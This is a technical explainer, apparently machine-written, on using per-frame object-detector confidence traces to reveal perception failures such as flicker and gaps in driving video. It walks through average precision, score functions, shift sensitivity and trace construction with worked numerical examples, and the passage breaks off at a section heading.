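# Object-detector confidence traces as a sign of perception failure in driving video

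## What a detector reports for each frame, and what average precision leaves out

An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that lists the objects in an image. Carmakers run detectors on images from a forward camera to find other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs. Each entry in the list has a rectangle around the object (the box), a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Researchers mostly compare detectors by average precision (AP), a single accuracy figure that pools every detection in a test set. A confidence trace is the series of scores that one detector gives one object, frame by frame, through a video. If a car drops out of the detector's output for half a second, AP over a large test set barely changes, but the trace has an obvious gap.

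### From a frame to a list of boxes

A dashcam frame might show a parked car close by, another car farther up the road and a pedestrian at the kerb. The network proposes many overlapping boxes for each object and scores each box. A filtering step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the highest-scoring box in each cluster and discards its near-duplicates. The remaining detections might be a car at 0.94, a car at 0.58, a pedestrian at 0.41, and a reflection in a shop window mislabelled as a car at 0.22.

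A score of 0.58 can safely be read as a 58% chance that the box holds a car only if someone has checked the detector's past results and found that about 58 in 100 boxes with that score do hold one. This match between scores and results is called calibration, and detectors do not have it automatically.

Braking software cannot do much with a long list of uncertain detections, so engineers set a detection threshold and discard every box that scores below it. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the two cars in the example frame but discards the pedestrian and the reflection. Lowering it to 0.3 brings the pedestrian back. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Perception Characteristics Distance* that vehicle control logic often treats an object as detected only when its score exceeds a fixed value. They illustrate the problem using a threshold of 0.4 and a car ahead on a highway. The car stays in view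 throughout, but beyond about 70 m its score fluctuates and at one point falls to 0.24.

There is no standard threshold. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) gives 0.5 as an example of what a user might choose, while *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) cites a video detector that ran at 0.8. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents, uses whichever threshold works best for each model on a validation set (images held back for tuning) and keeps it fixed for the test. This is sensible for a benchmark, but in a car the chosen threshold guarantees no particular rate of misses once conditions change, because the tuning data resemble the training data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies this weakness in two studies that tune thresholds in much the same way.

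### Right boxes, wrong boxes and misses

Grading a detector requires ground truth, meaning labels, drawn or checked by people, that record which objects are in a frame and where. A predicted box almost never exactly matches the labelled one, so graders measure the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the labelled box is 100 pixels wide and 80 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 75 × 80 = 6,000 pixels and together cover 8,000 + 8,000 − 6,000 = 10,000, so the IoU is 0.60.

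Under the customary minimum IoU of 0.5 that box is a true positive, a correct detection. Under a stricter minimum of 0.75 it would be a false positive, and the car would count as a miss (a false negative) unless some other box covered it better. Each label accepts only one box, which makes a duplicate on the same car a false positive too. Two ratios summarise the counts:

- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)
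- recall = true positives / (true positives + misses)

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the detection threshold. Lowering the threshold lets the detector report more boxes, so recall rises or stays the same, and precision usually falls.

### Average precision on six detections

AP avoids the choice of a threshold by running through all of them. Suppose a small test set contains five labelled cars and the detector reports six boxes. Sort the boxes by score, highest first, and work out precision and recall again after each one:

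| Score | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | yes | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.55 | no | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | yes | 0.67 | 0.8 |

The detector puts no box on one car, so recall stops at 0.8. Precision falls unevenly as recall rises, so the usual procedure first smooths it by taking, at each level of recall, the highest precision the detector reaches at that recall or any higher one. The smoothed precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.4, 0.75 up to 0.6, 0.67 up to 0.8, and zero beyond that. AP is the area under this curve, 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.67, which comes to 0.68.

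Benchmarks compute average precision differently. Oksuz and colleagues explain that the PASCAL VOC 2007 challenge sampled the staircase at 11 levels of recall, while the COCO benchmark samples it at 101. On these six boxes, the two methods give 0.71 and 0.69. COCO's main figure is also an average over 80 object classes and ten IoU minimums. *Seeing without Looking* (2019) describes the full procedure. Researchers usually call an average over classes mean average precision, or mAP.

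AP lets laboratories compare detectors without first agreeing on a confidence threshold, and a wrong box lowers AP more when its score is high. In an example from *Beyond mAP* (2022) with ten objects and ten boxes, one of which is wrong, AP is 0.81 if the wrong box has the highest score and 0.90 if it has the lowest. But very different precision-recall curves can have the same area. Oksuz and colleagues describe several hypothetical detectors that all have an AP of 0.5. One finds half the objects with no false alarms, while another finds every object but adds a near-duplicate box to each, a difference that would matter a good deal to a driver.

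### Lower scores in the same order

Halving every score in the table lowers the top box from 0.95 to 0.475 and the bottom one from 0.40 to 0.20, but doesn't change the order of the boxes. Precision and recall after each box therefore stay the same, and AP is still 0.68. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, though, the detector with its original scores keeps five boxes and finds three of the five cars, while with the halved scores, it keeps none.

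Any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order leaves AP unchanged. Oksuz and colleagues list this among the minor deficiencies of AP, and *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) illustrates it with two sets of identical boxes that have different scores but the same ranking, and hence the same AP. "Minor" seems fair when comparing detectors on a fixed set of photographs, but less so for a vehicle whose software applies one threshold to whatever images the camera delivers.

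This argument covers only rescalings that treat every box alike, and weather and distance seldom affect scores that way. If rain lowers the scores of distant cars only, those boxes drop below some false positives in the ranking, and AP falls. The size of the fall depends on how many false positives they drop below and how many such boxes the test set contains, not on whether any of them crossed the threshold.

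Detectors can rank differently by AP than by their performance at a fixed confidence threshold. *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026) found that YOLO11n had the highest COCO-style AP, but YOLOv10n had a better F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) at a threshold of 0.05. YOLOv10n scored 0.78, compared with 0.75 for YOLO11n, calculated from its published counts. YOLO11n missed fewer apples (46 versus 66) but produced more false positives (920 versus 745). Because the study tested apple detection rather than traffic and used a very permissive threshold, it shows only that the two rankings can differ.

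### The same frames in a different order

AP also leaves out time. The grader uses a box's frame only to match the box to the labels in that frame. It then adds the box to a list with its score and a mark of right or wrong. Shuffling the frames of the video changes neither the list nor AP.

Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, point out that a detector that finds an object only in the later half of its appearances gets the same mAP as one that finds it in every other frame. They also altered the output of a working detector on 120 video clips. Deleting the first five detections of every object, so that each was found later, lowered mAP only from 0.64 to 0.63, while the average delay before detection, by their measure, rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. They then raised the scores of detections that came at least 20 frames after an object first appeared, which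 increased mAP to 0.70 but barely changed the delay. The clips come from a general video collection and the manipulations were artificial, but they show that mAP can improve noticeably even when no object is detected sooner.

For example, a car might be in view for ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second, or 300 frames. Detector A misses it in every tenth frame, while detector B misses it in 30 consecutive frames. Both find the car in 270 of the 300 frames, so both have a recall of 0.90. If their correct detections also have the same scores and they make the same false positives, their AP is identical too.

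At 48 km/h, the vehicle carrying the camera travels about 44 cm during each of detector A's misses, which last a thirtieth of a second. It travels 13.3 m during the full second in which detector B reports nothing.

The difference grows when a tracker is added. A tracker is software that links detections of the same object across frames, and it can fill a short gap by predicting where the object's box should be. *Albireo* (2026), a framework for running video detection on small devices, does this for objects that the detector recently scored high, but only for up to two consecutive misses. In pilot runs, waiting for 5 or 8 frames lowered accuracy because out-of-date boxes stayed on the screen. A tracker with a two-frame limit would cover all of detector A's misses but would drop the car almost immediately in detector B's gap.

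The consequences of a missing second also depend on who is driving. With driver assistance, a human is driving. According to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), the person in the driver's seat must constantly supervise these features and steer or brake as needed, even with their feet off the pedals. An attentive driver may well see the car that detector B has lost. Automated driving starts at Level 3 of the same scale. From there up, the system performs the complete driving task, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Nobody has the job of watching for the lost car at those levels, so only the rest of the system can make up for the detector's miss.

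### The confidence trace

A confidence trace is one object's confidence scores from one detector, ordered by time or distance. Building one requires a rule for choosing the object's box in each frame. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) gives a workable rule, which is to take the highest score for the object's class among the boxes whose IoU with the object's label exceeds 0.5. Applying this rule to frames 1 to T gives the trace s₁, s₂, …, s_T, with a blank wherever no box qualifies.

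Plotted this way, detectors A and B no longer look alike, because A's trace has thirty dips, each one frame wide, and B's has a single dip one second long. A run of frames below the threshold is called a gap, and repeated crossings of the threshold are called flicker. The trace also shows the margin between the score and the threshold, which recall at a fixed threshold discards. An object that scores 0.95 in every frame and one that scores 0.52 in every frame both have a recall of 1 at a threshold of 0.5, but a little rain might be enough to make the detector lose the second object.

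AP measures how well a detector ranks correct boxes above incorrect ones over a whole test set. A trace shows when the detector first picked up a particular car, whether it kept detecting it, and how close it came to losing it. Neither can replace the other. A trace built by the rule above includes only boxes that overlap a real object, so it does not record false alarms elsewhere in the frame. A useless detector that gave every patch of road a score of 0.99 would therefore have flawless traces.

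The idea of a confidence trace developed over several papers. In *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking*, Zhang and Wang (2016) counted how often an object's status flips between detected and missed. They knew of no earlier work on stability in video detection. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) examined how an image classifier's score for an otter changes as the animal shifts its posture. Hosoya and colleagues published their per-frame score in 2019. In *PaniCar*, a study of flashing emergency lights, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) plotted such scores against time and called the result a "confidence score signal".

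## How the confidence score is computed and why it moves between similar frames

A standard detector processes each video frame independently, so certain changes in the pixels can cut a car's score from 0.8 to 0.4 in a thirtieth of a second. How easily this happens depends partly on how the detector computes the score.

### Turning raw outputs into scores

The last layer of the network produces a raw number for each class, which can be positive or negative and of any size. Most detectors convert these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 with one of two functions. The softmax makes the classes compete. It raises e to the power of each raw number z and divides by the total:

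softmax score of class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

The scores of all classes, including a "background" class for boxes with no object in them, add up to 1. The sigmoid treats each class separately:

sigmoid score of class k = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_k))

Suppose the raw outputs for one box are 3.0 for "car", 2.0 for "truck" and 1.0 for "background". The softmax gives the car a score of 0.67. If the vehicle looks slightly more like a truck in the next frame and the truck output rises to 2.5, the car score drops to 0.57, although the car output is still 3.0. A sigmoid would give 0.95 in both frames. With a softmax, a van's trace can dip because the score is split between two types of vehicle, even if the background score stays low.

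The sigmoid is steepest in the middle. Lowering the raw number from 0 to −0.5 reduces the score from 0.50 to 0.38, while lowering it from 4.0 to 3.5 only reduces it from 0.98 to 0.97. The same small disturbance barely changes the score of a nearby car when that score is close to 1, but it can push a distant car's score below a threshold of 0.5.

### Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet

Faster R-CNN works in two stages. In the first, which Ren, He and colleagues describe in *Faster R-CNN* (2015), a small network slides over the image and considers nine reference boxes, or anchors, at each position. It gives each one an objectness score, an estimate of whether the box holds an object of any kind. A few hundred of the resulting proposals go on to the second stage, which comes from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). This stage computes a softmax over all classes plus background for each proposed region,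 and the value for "car" becomes the confidence score. Objectness helps decide which regions reach the second stage but is not used to compute the final score.

Girshick trained the second stage using regions with an IoU of at least 0.5 with a labelled object as examples of that object's class, and regions with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 as background. A region that barely reaches 0.5 has the same training target as one that fits perfectly, so the score carries little information about how well the box fits. The network also adjusts each region to fit the object better, but it computes the score from the region as first proposed, so the score refers to a slightly different rectangle from the box printed next to it.

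*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) removed the proposal stage. Its detector covers the image with a fixed set of default boxes and computes a softmax over classes and background for each one. Box quality is again used only in training, as an overlap cut-off of 0.5.

A one-stage detector of this sort often has to score around 100,000 candidate boxes per image, nearly all of them on empty background. In training, these easy cases can swamp the few difficult ones. For their detector RetinaNet, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, used one sigmoid per class and changed the training penalty to deal with the imbalance. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, the usual penalty is −log(p). The focal loss is

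−(1 − p)^γ × log(p)

and γ = 2 worked best in their experiments. At p = 0.9 the extra factor is 0.01, which cuts the penalty to a hundredth. At p = 0.5 it only cuts it to a quarter. Training therefore puts very little pressure on a score of 0.9 to climb towards 1. This is one reason not to assume that 0.8 from RetinaNet means the same as 0.8 from Faster R-CNN, a question of calibration.

### YOLO and the transformer detectors

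*You Only Look Once* (2015), which introduced the first version of YOLO, defines a box's confidence as the probability that it holds an object multiplied by its IoU with that object. The detector then multiplies this confidence by the class probability. A box confidence of 0.7 and a class probability of 0.8 for "car" give a score of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A dip in a trace of these scores could mean that the network has become less sure of the class or that the box fits the object less closely, and the product alone is not enough to tell which.

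YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 have no separate objectness output, so their confidence score is the sigmoid of the class output. The score also reflects box quality, because the training target for a matched box depends on how well the predicted box overlaps the label, rather than always being 1.

DETR-type detectors output a fixed number of predictions, using a transformer network that lets every part of the image influence every prediction. During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one prediction, so a second box on the same car counts as an error. As *Albireo* notes, this one-to-one training makes non-maximum suppression unnecessary, and the recent YOLO26 also works without it. The original DETR scored classes using a softmax with an extra "no object" class, while many of its successors use a sigmoid per class.

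### When duplicate removal keeps a different box

Most older detectors need non-maximum suppression, which uses a fixed overlap limit to decide which boxes are duplicates. *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure that deletes every box overlapping the highest-scoring one by more than this limit, then repeats the step with the remaining boxes. Fast R-CNN does this separately for each class, so a car box can suppress another car box but not a pedestrian box.

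A small change in the scores can abruptly change which box the detector keeps. Suppose a labelled car is 100 pixels wide and the detector proposes two boxes of the right size. Box P is 5 pixels too far to the right and box Q is 36 pixels too far. Their IoUs with the label are 0.90 and 0.47, and their IoU with each other is 0.53. With an overlap limit of 0.5, the detector keeps only one of them.

| | Score of P | Score of Q | Surviving box | Its IoU with the label | Point on the trace |
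|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 0.81 | 0.79 | P | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Frame 2 | 0.79 | 0.80 | Q | 0.47 | blank |

Neither score changed by more than 0.02. The trace still has a gap in frame 2 because it includes only boxes with an IoU above 0.5. A driver's display would show a car in both frames, shifted 31 pixels sideways between them. Gaps of this kind come from errors in the box's position, not from failures to detect the car.

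Two real cars can also trigger the deletion. When one car partly hides another, their boxes might overlap by 0.49 in one frame and 0.51 in the next. The detector then deletes the lower-scoring car, and its trace drops from, say, 0.7 to nothing. Detectors without non-maximum suppression avoid this problem, but anything that changes their raw outputs can still move their scores.

### What a shift of one pixel does

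Even in a parked car, vibration can move the image by a pixel. A network built from convolutions ought to cope, since a convolution applies the same pattern detector at every position, and moving the object should simply move the response. The trouble comes from downsampling. To save computation, networks repeatedly discard part of their intermediate results, for example by keeping only every second value. Azulay and Weiss explain the effect in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* with a detector for some part of an object that fires only when the part is exactly centred. The numbers here are made up, but the mechanism is theirs:

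| | Responses along a row | Every second value, from the first | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 8, 0 | 8 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Original, blurred first | 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0 | 4 |
| Shifted, blurred first | 0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |

In the second row, the response falls between the samples and is lost. Blurring before sampling spreads the response out, so the total is the same for both positions. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) proposes this remedy, known as anti-aliasing.

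Real networks downsample several times. In one network that Azulay and Weiss tested, the combined downsampling factor is about 60, so they expect exactly the same output for only 1 in 60² (3,600) possible shifts. Ren and colleagues say in a footnote that their method is unaffected by an object's position only "up to the network's total stride", meaning the combined downsampling factor.

Azulay and Weiss measured the effect by showing six image classifiers 1,000 photographs each, before and after a one-pixel shift. In the first test, they cut a square from the photograph, much as in training, and moved the square by a pixel. The top-ranked class changed in 6% of cases for one version of the classifier ResNet50 and 14% for another. In the second, they shrank the photograph and moved it by a pixel on a black background, and the figures rose to 20% and 29%. The probability of the original top-ranked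 class changed by about 0.04 to 0.06 on average in the first test and about 0.09 in the second. These average changes are the closest results from this period to what a confidence trace records, but they describe classifiers labelling whole photographs, and a dashcam frame differs from both set-ups.

### Shifts in object detectors

Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, tried something similar with detectors. They placed each image of the COCO validation set on a black background in four positions that differed by at most one pixel horizontally and vertically. A search procedure then picked one position per image to make AP as high as possible over the whole set, and again to make it as low as possible. They report AP at a minimum IoU of 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 100:

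| Detector | Unshifted | Lowest | Highest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

The gap between the best and worst positions is larger than the gap between some of the detectors. It is deliberately extreme, since no camera would land on the worst position in every one of thousands of images. Individual cases matter more for a trace. In examples shown with a threshold of 0.4, detections appear or vanish between two such versions of a photograph, and one animal is labelled an elephant in the first and a cow in the second. Manfredi and Wang considered measuring how much each object's score varied, which would have been ideal for this report, but chose AP because it also covers false positives and box position.

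Anti-aliasing reduced the difference for Faster R-CNN from 6.4 to 4.6 points, with little effect on its ordinary accuracy. A finer output grid reduced the difference for CenterNet only from 8.1 to 7.6. CenterNet was also the only one of the three detectors trained extensively on randomly cropped images, which should have made it insensitive to position, yet it had the largest difference. That comparison is suggestive at best, because CenterNet differs from the others in many ways, including a simpler method of removing duplicate detections.

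### Neighbouring frames of real video

When an object shifts in real video, it also turns a little, the light changes and the background moves. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) collected groups of neighbouring frames from general video collections, taking one frame from each clip and up to ten frames on either side (about 0.3 seconds each way). Four trained reviewers compared the frames in pairs and threw out pairs that differed noticeably in motion, background or blur. About 81% of the pairs passed.

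The researchers then graded the model on its worst frame in each group. Three detectors lost 12.5 to 15.7 points of mAP. A Faster R-CNN, for example, fell from 62.8 to 48.8. The losses were still 10.6 to 12.4 points when a detector only had to place the box correctly, regardless of class. So the detectors were failing to place boxes correctly, and confusion between classes, such as similar animals, cannot explain most of the drop.

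Grading on the worst of about 21 frames is harsh, because a model that failed on 1% of frames at random would still fail at least once in 19% of such groups. Shankar and colleagues cite an earlier study that used a less stringent measure and found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% of their accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Both results can be true of the same model if it gives similar answers on most neighbouring frames but occasionally gives a different one.

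Further training on video did little to make the classifiers in this study more consistent across similar frames. On one of the two collections, ResNet50 became much more accurate after training on video frames, but its accuracy still dropped 15.1 points from the original frame to the worst one, compared with 15.0 before.

### Blur, exposure and compression

The reviewers had removed pairs with an obvious change in blur, so road video is likely to be harder than these tests. If a camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, and the vehicle turns at 20 degrees per second, the scene moves across the image at about 640 pixels per second. A 10-millisecond exposure then smears every edge over about 6 pixels, which is trivial for a car 200 pixels wide but serious for one 20 pixels wide. Automatic exposure adds jumps in brightness, most obviously at a tunnel mouth, and bright lights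 can spread flare across part of the image.

Compression changes pixels even when nothing in front of the camera moves. Video formats such as H.264 store some frames in full, as keyframes, and store most of the others as changes from neighbouring frames. Picture quality can therefore rise and fall in a regular cycle. If a parked car's score dips once per keyframe interval, compression is a more likely cause than a change in the scene.

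Shankar and colleagues tested whether compression artefacts could explain their results, using classifiers that were each trained on images with one type of added damage, such as noise, blur or JPEG compression. The median drop was 15.6 points on one video collection and 16.6 on the other, no better than for models without this training. This counts somewhat against compression as the main cause. But JPEG compresses each picture separately, so it doesn't reproduce the frame-to-frame cycle of video compression, and training against a type of damage doesn't always remove its effect. It is still unknown how far video compression alone moves a detector's score.

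### Distant objects

Distance makes all of this worse. With the same camera, a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high covers about 150 × 125 pixels at 20 m, but only 25 × 21 at 120 m. Detectors usually shrink the image before processing it. The smaller version of SSD shrinks it to 300 × 300 pixels, which leaves the distant car less than 4 pixels wide. Liu and colleagues found that SSD did much worse on small objects than on large ones.

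A position error also lowers the IoU more for a small box than for a large one. If a detector places the box for a 100-pixel-wide car 3 pixels too far to one side, the IoU is still 0.94. For a car 10 pixels wide, the same error lowers the IoU to 0.54, barely enough to count as a match.

With RetinaNet, the difficulty starts in training. Its smallest anchors have an area of 32 × 32 pixels, and Lin and colleagues treated an anchor as background if its IoU with every labelled object was below 0.4. If the software scales the frame to a height of 800 pixels, the car at 120 m measures about 18 × 15 pixels, and its best possible IoU with any anchor is about 0.28. Under the published rule, training would teach the network that this car is background. A user can change the image size or the anchors, but the original settings should produce a weak and ragged trace at that distance.

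### Current detectors on dashcam video

The shift and video studies above used detectors that are now at least six years old. Newer detectors are more accurate, and some no longer use non-maximum suppression, so the older results may not apply to them. Recent measurements on driving video are hard to find, and the most useful ones are a by-product of *Albireo*, the small-device framework whose tracker fills gaps of up to two frames. Its developers ran YOLO11x, YOLO26x and RF-DETR-Large, a transformer detector, on 200 dashcam clips with a threshold of 0.5. They define "detector flicker" as briefly missing an object that remains visible, and name partial occlusion, lighting changes, motion blur and changes in size as causes.

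Albireo measured how often a detector run returned no match for at least one object that the tracker had already confirmed and whose last match had scored at least 0.5. The share was 61% of runs with YOLO26x and 56% with each of the other two detectors. Neither detector that works without non-maximum suppression did better than YOLO11x.

These percentages count frames in which at least one confirmed object dropped out, so they can be high even when few objects do. If a typical frame contained ten confirmed objects and each dropped out independently, a rate of about 9% per object would be enough to produce 61%. Nobody checked each case by eye, so some of the missing cars may have driven out of view or behind a lorry. The labelled frames were also a fifth of a second apart, which gave the scene more time to change than it would have between consecutive frames of ordinary video.

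Some indirect evidence suggests that many of the objects were still there. When Albireo filled the gaps with predicted boxes, AP rose from 0.577 to 0.617, which would be unlikely if most of those boxes had been on empty road. However, part of the gain may have come from running the detector on more of the frames in that version.

Qian, Feng and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *COVTrack++* about tracking software that handles hundreds of object types. They write that scores are so sensitive to slight changes in appearance that a valid object can fall below the threshold in the next frame. Their method raises a low score if the box matches an object recently tracked with high confidence. Both teams, working on different problems in 2026, felt the need to build a correction for flicker into their systems.

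### A baseline from undisturbed video

A dip in a trace is therefore weak evidence that anything unusual has happened. Suppose a detector's score for cars 60 to 80 m away falls below the threshold in 3% of frames in clear weather. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second contain 18,000 frames, so if such a car is always in view, about 540 frames will fall below the threshold. Someone who looks only at rainy footage will find hundreds of low-scoring frames and may blame the rain for all of them.

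The comparison video has to come from the same camera without the suspected disturbance, and be processed by the same version of the detector with the same image size, threshold and compression. The comparison should also be between objects at similar distances, since a level of flicker that is ordinary at 80 m would be a bad sign at 15 m. The length of the dips matters as well as their number. If the clear-weather dips never last more than two frames, a gap of fifteen frames in the rain stands out even if the overall share of missed frames is still 3%.

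Two drives are hard to match closely because the traffic is never the same twice. If the disturbance can be added to existing footage, the original clip is a better baseline because every car is in the same place in both versions. Another check that needs no second drive is Manfredi and Wang's method, which runs the detector on a few copies of each frame, shifted by one pixel, to measure how much an object's score varies when nothing on the road has changed. If a car's score ranges from 0.45 to 0.62 across the copies, a drop from 0.58 to 0.47 in the original video needs no further explanation.

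## How a confidence trace is produced from video

Producing a confidence trace requires a video, a detector and a rule for deciding which of the detector's boxes belongs to the object. Running the detector is routine, but the rule needs more care because two reasonable rules can produce very different traces from the same detections.

### The procedure

1. Decode the video into frames and keep each frame's timestamp. If someone assumes 30 frames a second for a camera that records 24, every oscillation looks 25% faster than it was, and a one-second gap shrinks to 0.8 seconds.
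2. Resize each frame as the detector expects, including any padding.
3. Run the detector with the detection threshold near zero, for example 0.001. At a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.45 and 0.02 would both leave a blank.
4. Pick the box that belongs to the object.
5. Record its score, class and position, or record that there was no box.
6. Store the result against time, distance or both.

```
trace = empty list
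for each (frame, time) in video:
    image = resize(frame, input_size)
    boxes = detector(image, threshold = 0.001)
    box   = pick(boxes, object, time)
    if box exists:
        add (time, distance, box.score, box.class, box.position) to trace
    else:
        add (time, distance, blank, reason) to trace
```

With the low threshold in step 3, anyone can still apply a threshold of 0.5 to the stored scores later. The extra boxes don't affect higher-scoring ones, because ordinary non-maximum suppression removes a box only when it overlaps one with a higher score.

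The input size in step 2 can change a trace considerably. *PTC-IoU* (Geng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a method for judging detections without labels on small roadside computers, used a small Faster R-CNN at two sizes. The software scaled the shorter side of the frame to 320 pixels in the speed tests and to as much as 800 in the accuracy tests. A car 50 pixels wide in a 1,920 × 1,080 frame would be about 15 pixels wide at the first size and 35 at the second.

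Storing scores against distance makes it easier to compare drives at different speeds, but the distance must be measured too. For their rain dataset, Jiang and colleagues recorded the positions of the target objects with differential GPS, which uses a fixed ground station to correct satellite positions, and synchronised the clocks of all the sensors. At 48 km/h, a clock error of a tenth of a second shifts every score by 1.3 m. Keeping the timestamps as well is useful when the vehicle stops, because a minute of flicker at a red light would appear as a single vertical line on a plot against distance.

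### Which box belongs to the object

Suppose a camera is following car A when car B overtakes. The detector misses A in frame 3, and B is moving so fast across the image that its box in that frame overlaps A's last box more than B's own last box.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's score for A | 0.62 | 0.55 | no box | 0.58 |
| Detector's score for B | not in view | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
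| Trace of A, by overlap with labels | 0.62 | 0.55 | blank | 0.58 |
| Trace of A, by tracker identity | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Trace of A, by highest-scoring car | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Only the trace built from labels has the gap. The other two seem to show a car that the detector recognises better and better.

Overlap with ground truth is the most reliable of these rules, but taking the box with the best overlap can select a low-scoring box when the score threshold is near zero. For example, a detector without non-maximum suppression might report two boxes on the same car, one with an IoU of 0.86 and a score of 0.91, the other with an IoU of 0.88 and a score of 0.07. Choosing the box with the best overlap would put 0.07 in the trace, while the rule from Hosoya and colleagues would use the higher score, 0.91.

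The drawback is the time labelling takes. One minute of video at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, so labelling a single car at ten seconds per frame would take five hours. Labelling every tenth frame and interpolating cuts this to half an hour, but an interpolated label can miss the car when the car brakes or the camera jolts. The trace then has a gap that the detector did not cause. If the camera and the car both stand still, one label is enough for the whole clip.

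A tracker needs no labels. Geng and colleagues link neighbouring frames by repeatedly pairing the two unmatched boxes of the same class with the largest IoU, stopping when the best remaining IoU is below 0.5. They also measure how clear each match is by subtracting the second-best IoU from the best and dividing the result by the best. If a car's box overlaps two earlier boxes with IoUs of 0.8 and 0.2, the measure is 0.75, a clear match. If the IoUs are 0.8 and 0.75, it is 0.06, and the link could easily be wrong. Someone building a trace could use this measure to find the few frames worth checking by eye.

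In the example above, the tracker made an identity switch, passing A's identity to B. A tracker can also split one car into two identities if it loses the car in a gap and treats it as new when it returns. This makes a short miss look longer. *Albireo* explains that a tracker may delete an object after one missed frame and then wait for several detections before reporting it again. If it waits for three detections, a single missed frame removes the car from the tracker's output for three frames.

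Splits are easier to repair than switches. *TOC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well video-language models keep track of objects, builds its questions on tracks from SAM 3, a model that finds and follows objects named in a text prompt. It merges two tracks if they have the same label, do not overlap in time and line up in position. It does not repair suspected switches, but records them and lowers the track's overall score. Flagging switches instead of repairing them seems right for confidence traces too, because a bad repair would be harder to notice than a flagged switch.

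The trace should contain the detector's original score, whichever tracker links the detections. *Detector-in-the-Loop Tracking* (2026), which locates the opening between the vocal cords in medical video, combines a detector with SAM 2, an earlier version of SAM 3. SAM 2's score predicts how well its outline fits the object. Comparing it directly with the detector's score is unreliable because the two have different ranges and distributions. Other trackers alter the detector's score. *BoostTrack++* (2024) raises the score of a weak box that is close to an object's predicted position. In one of its examples, a box with a score of 0.35 overlaps the predicted position of an object that had gone unmatched for 27 frames, almost a second at 30 frames per second. The higher score may help the tracker recover the object, but in a trace it would hide how weak the detection was.

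The simplest method is to take the highest-scoring box of the target's class. Jiang and colleagues did this with no score threshold, picking one "car" or "person" box per image. Their closed test track had one red sedan and one dummy pedestrian as targets, so there was little else to pick. On an ordinary street, the trace would switch to whichever car scored highest, usually a nearby one.

They then multiplied the score by the box's IoU with a hand-drawn label. This exposes a jump to a different car, because that car's box normally has an IoU of 0 with the label, which makes the product 0. But it also hides real detections. In frame 2 of the example, the product would be 0 even though the detector found car A with a score of 0.55. Using the labels to choose the box would avoid this.

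### Frames without a box

Suppose a detector gives a car a confidence score of 0.9 in the first, second and fourth of four consecutive frames, but misses it in the third. The average score is 2.7 / 3 = 0.90 if the missed frame is skipped, and 2.7 / 4 = 0.675 if it is counted as zero. The first average reflects only how high the car scored when it was detected, while the second also reflects how often it was detected. Averages from two detectors are comparable only if both treat missed frames the same way.

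In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) count missing detections as zero. In their stop-sign simulations, they also set every score below 0.20 to zero before averaging over five detectors. This removes boxes that are mostly noise, but it also treats a weak detection the same as no detection. If the third score in the example were 0.19, the average would be 0.72 without the cut-off and 0.675 with it.

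Zero is also the wrong value when there was nothing to detect. If a lorry hides the car in a fifth frame, counting that frame as zero lowers the average to 2.7 / 5 = 0.54, even though the detector missed nothing in that frame. The record should therefore keep the blank and state the reason for it: the car was out of view, the detector reported no box, or the linking rule found no match. Anyone who needs an average can then fill the blanks consistently. Plots should show the blank too, since a straight line across it from 0.9 to 0.9 hides the gap.

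### When the class changes

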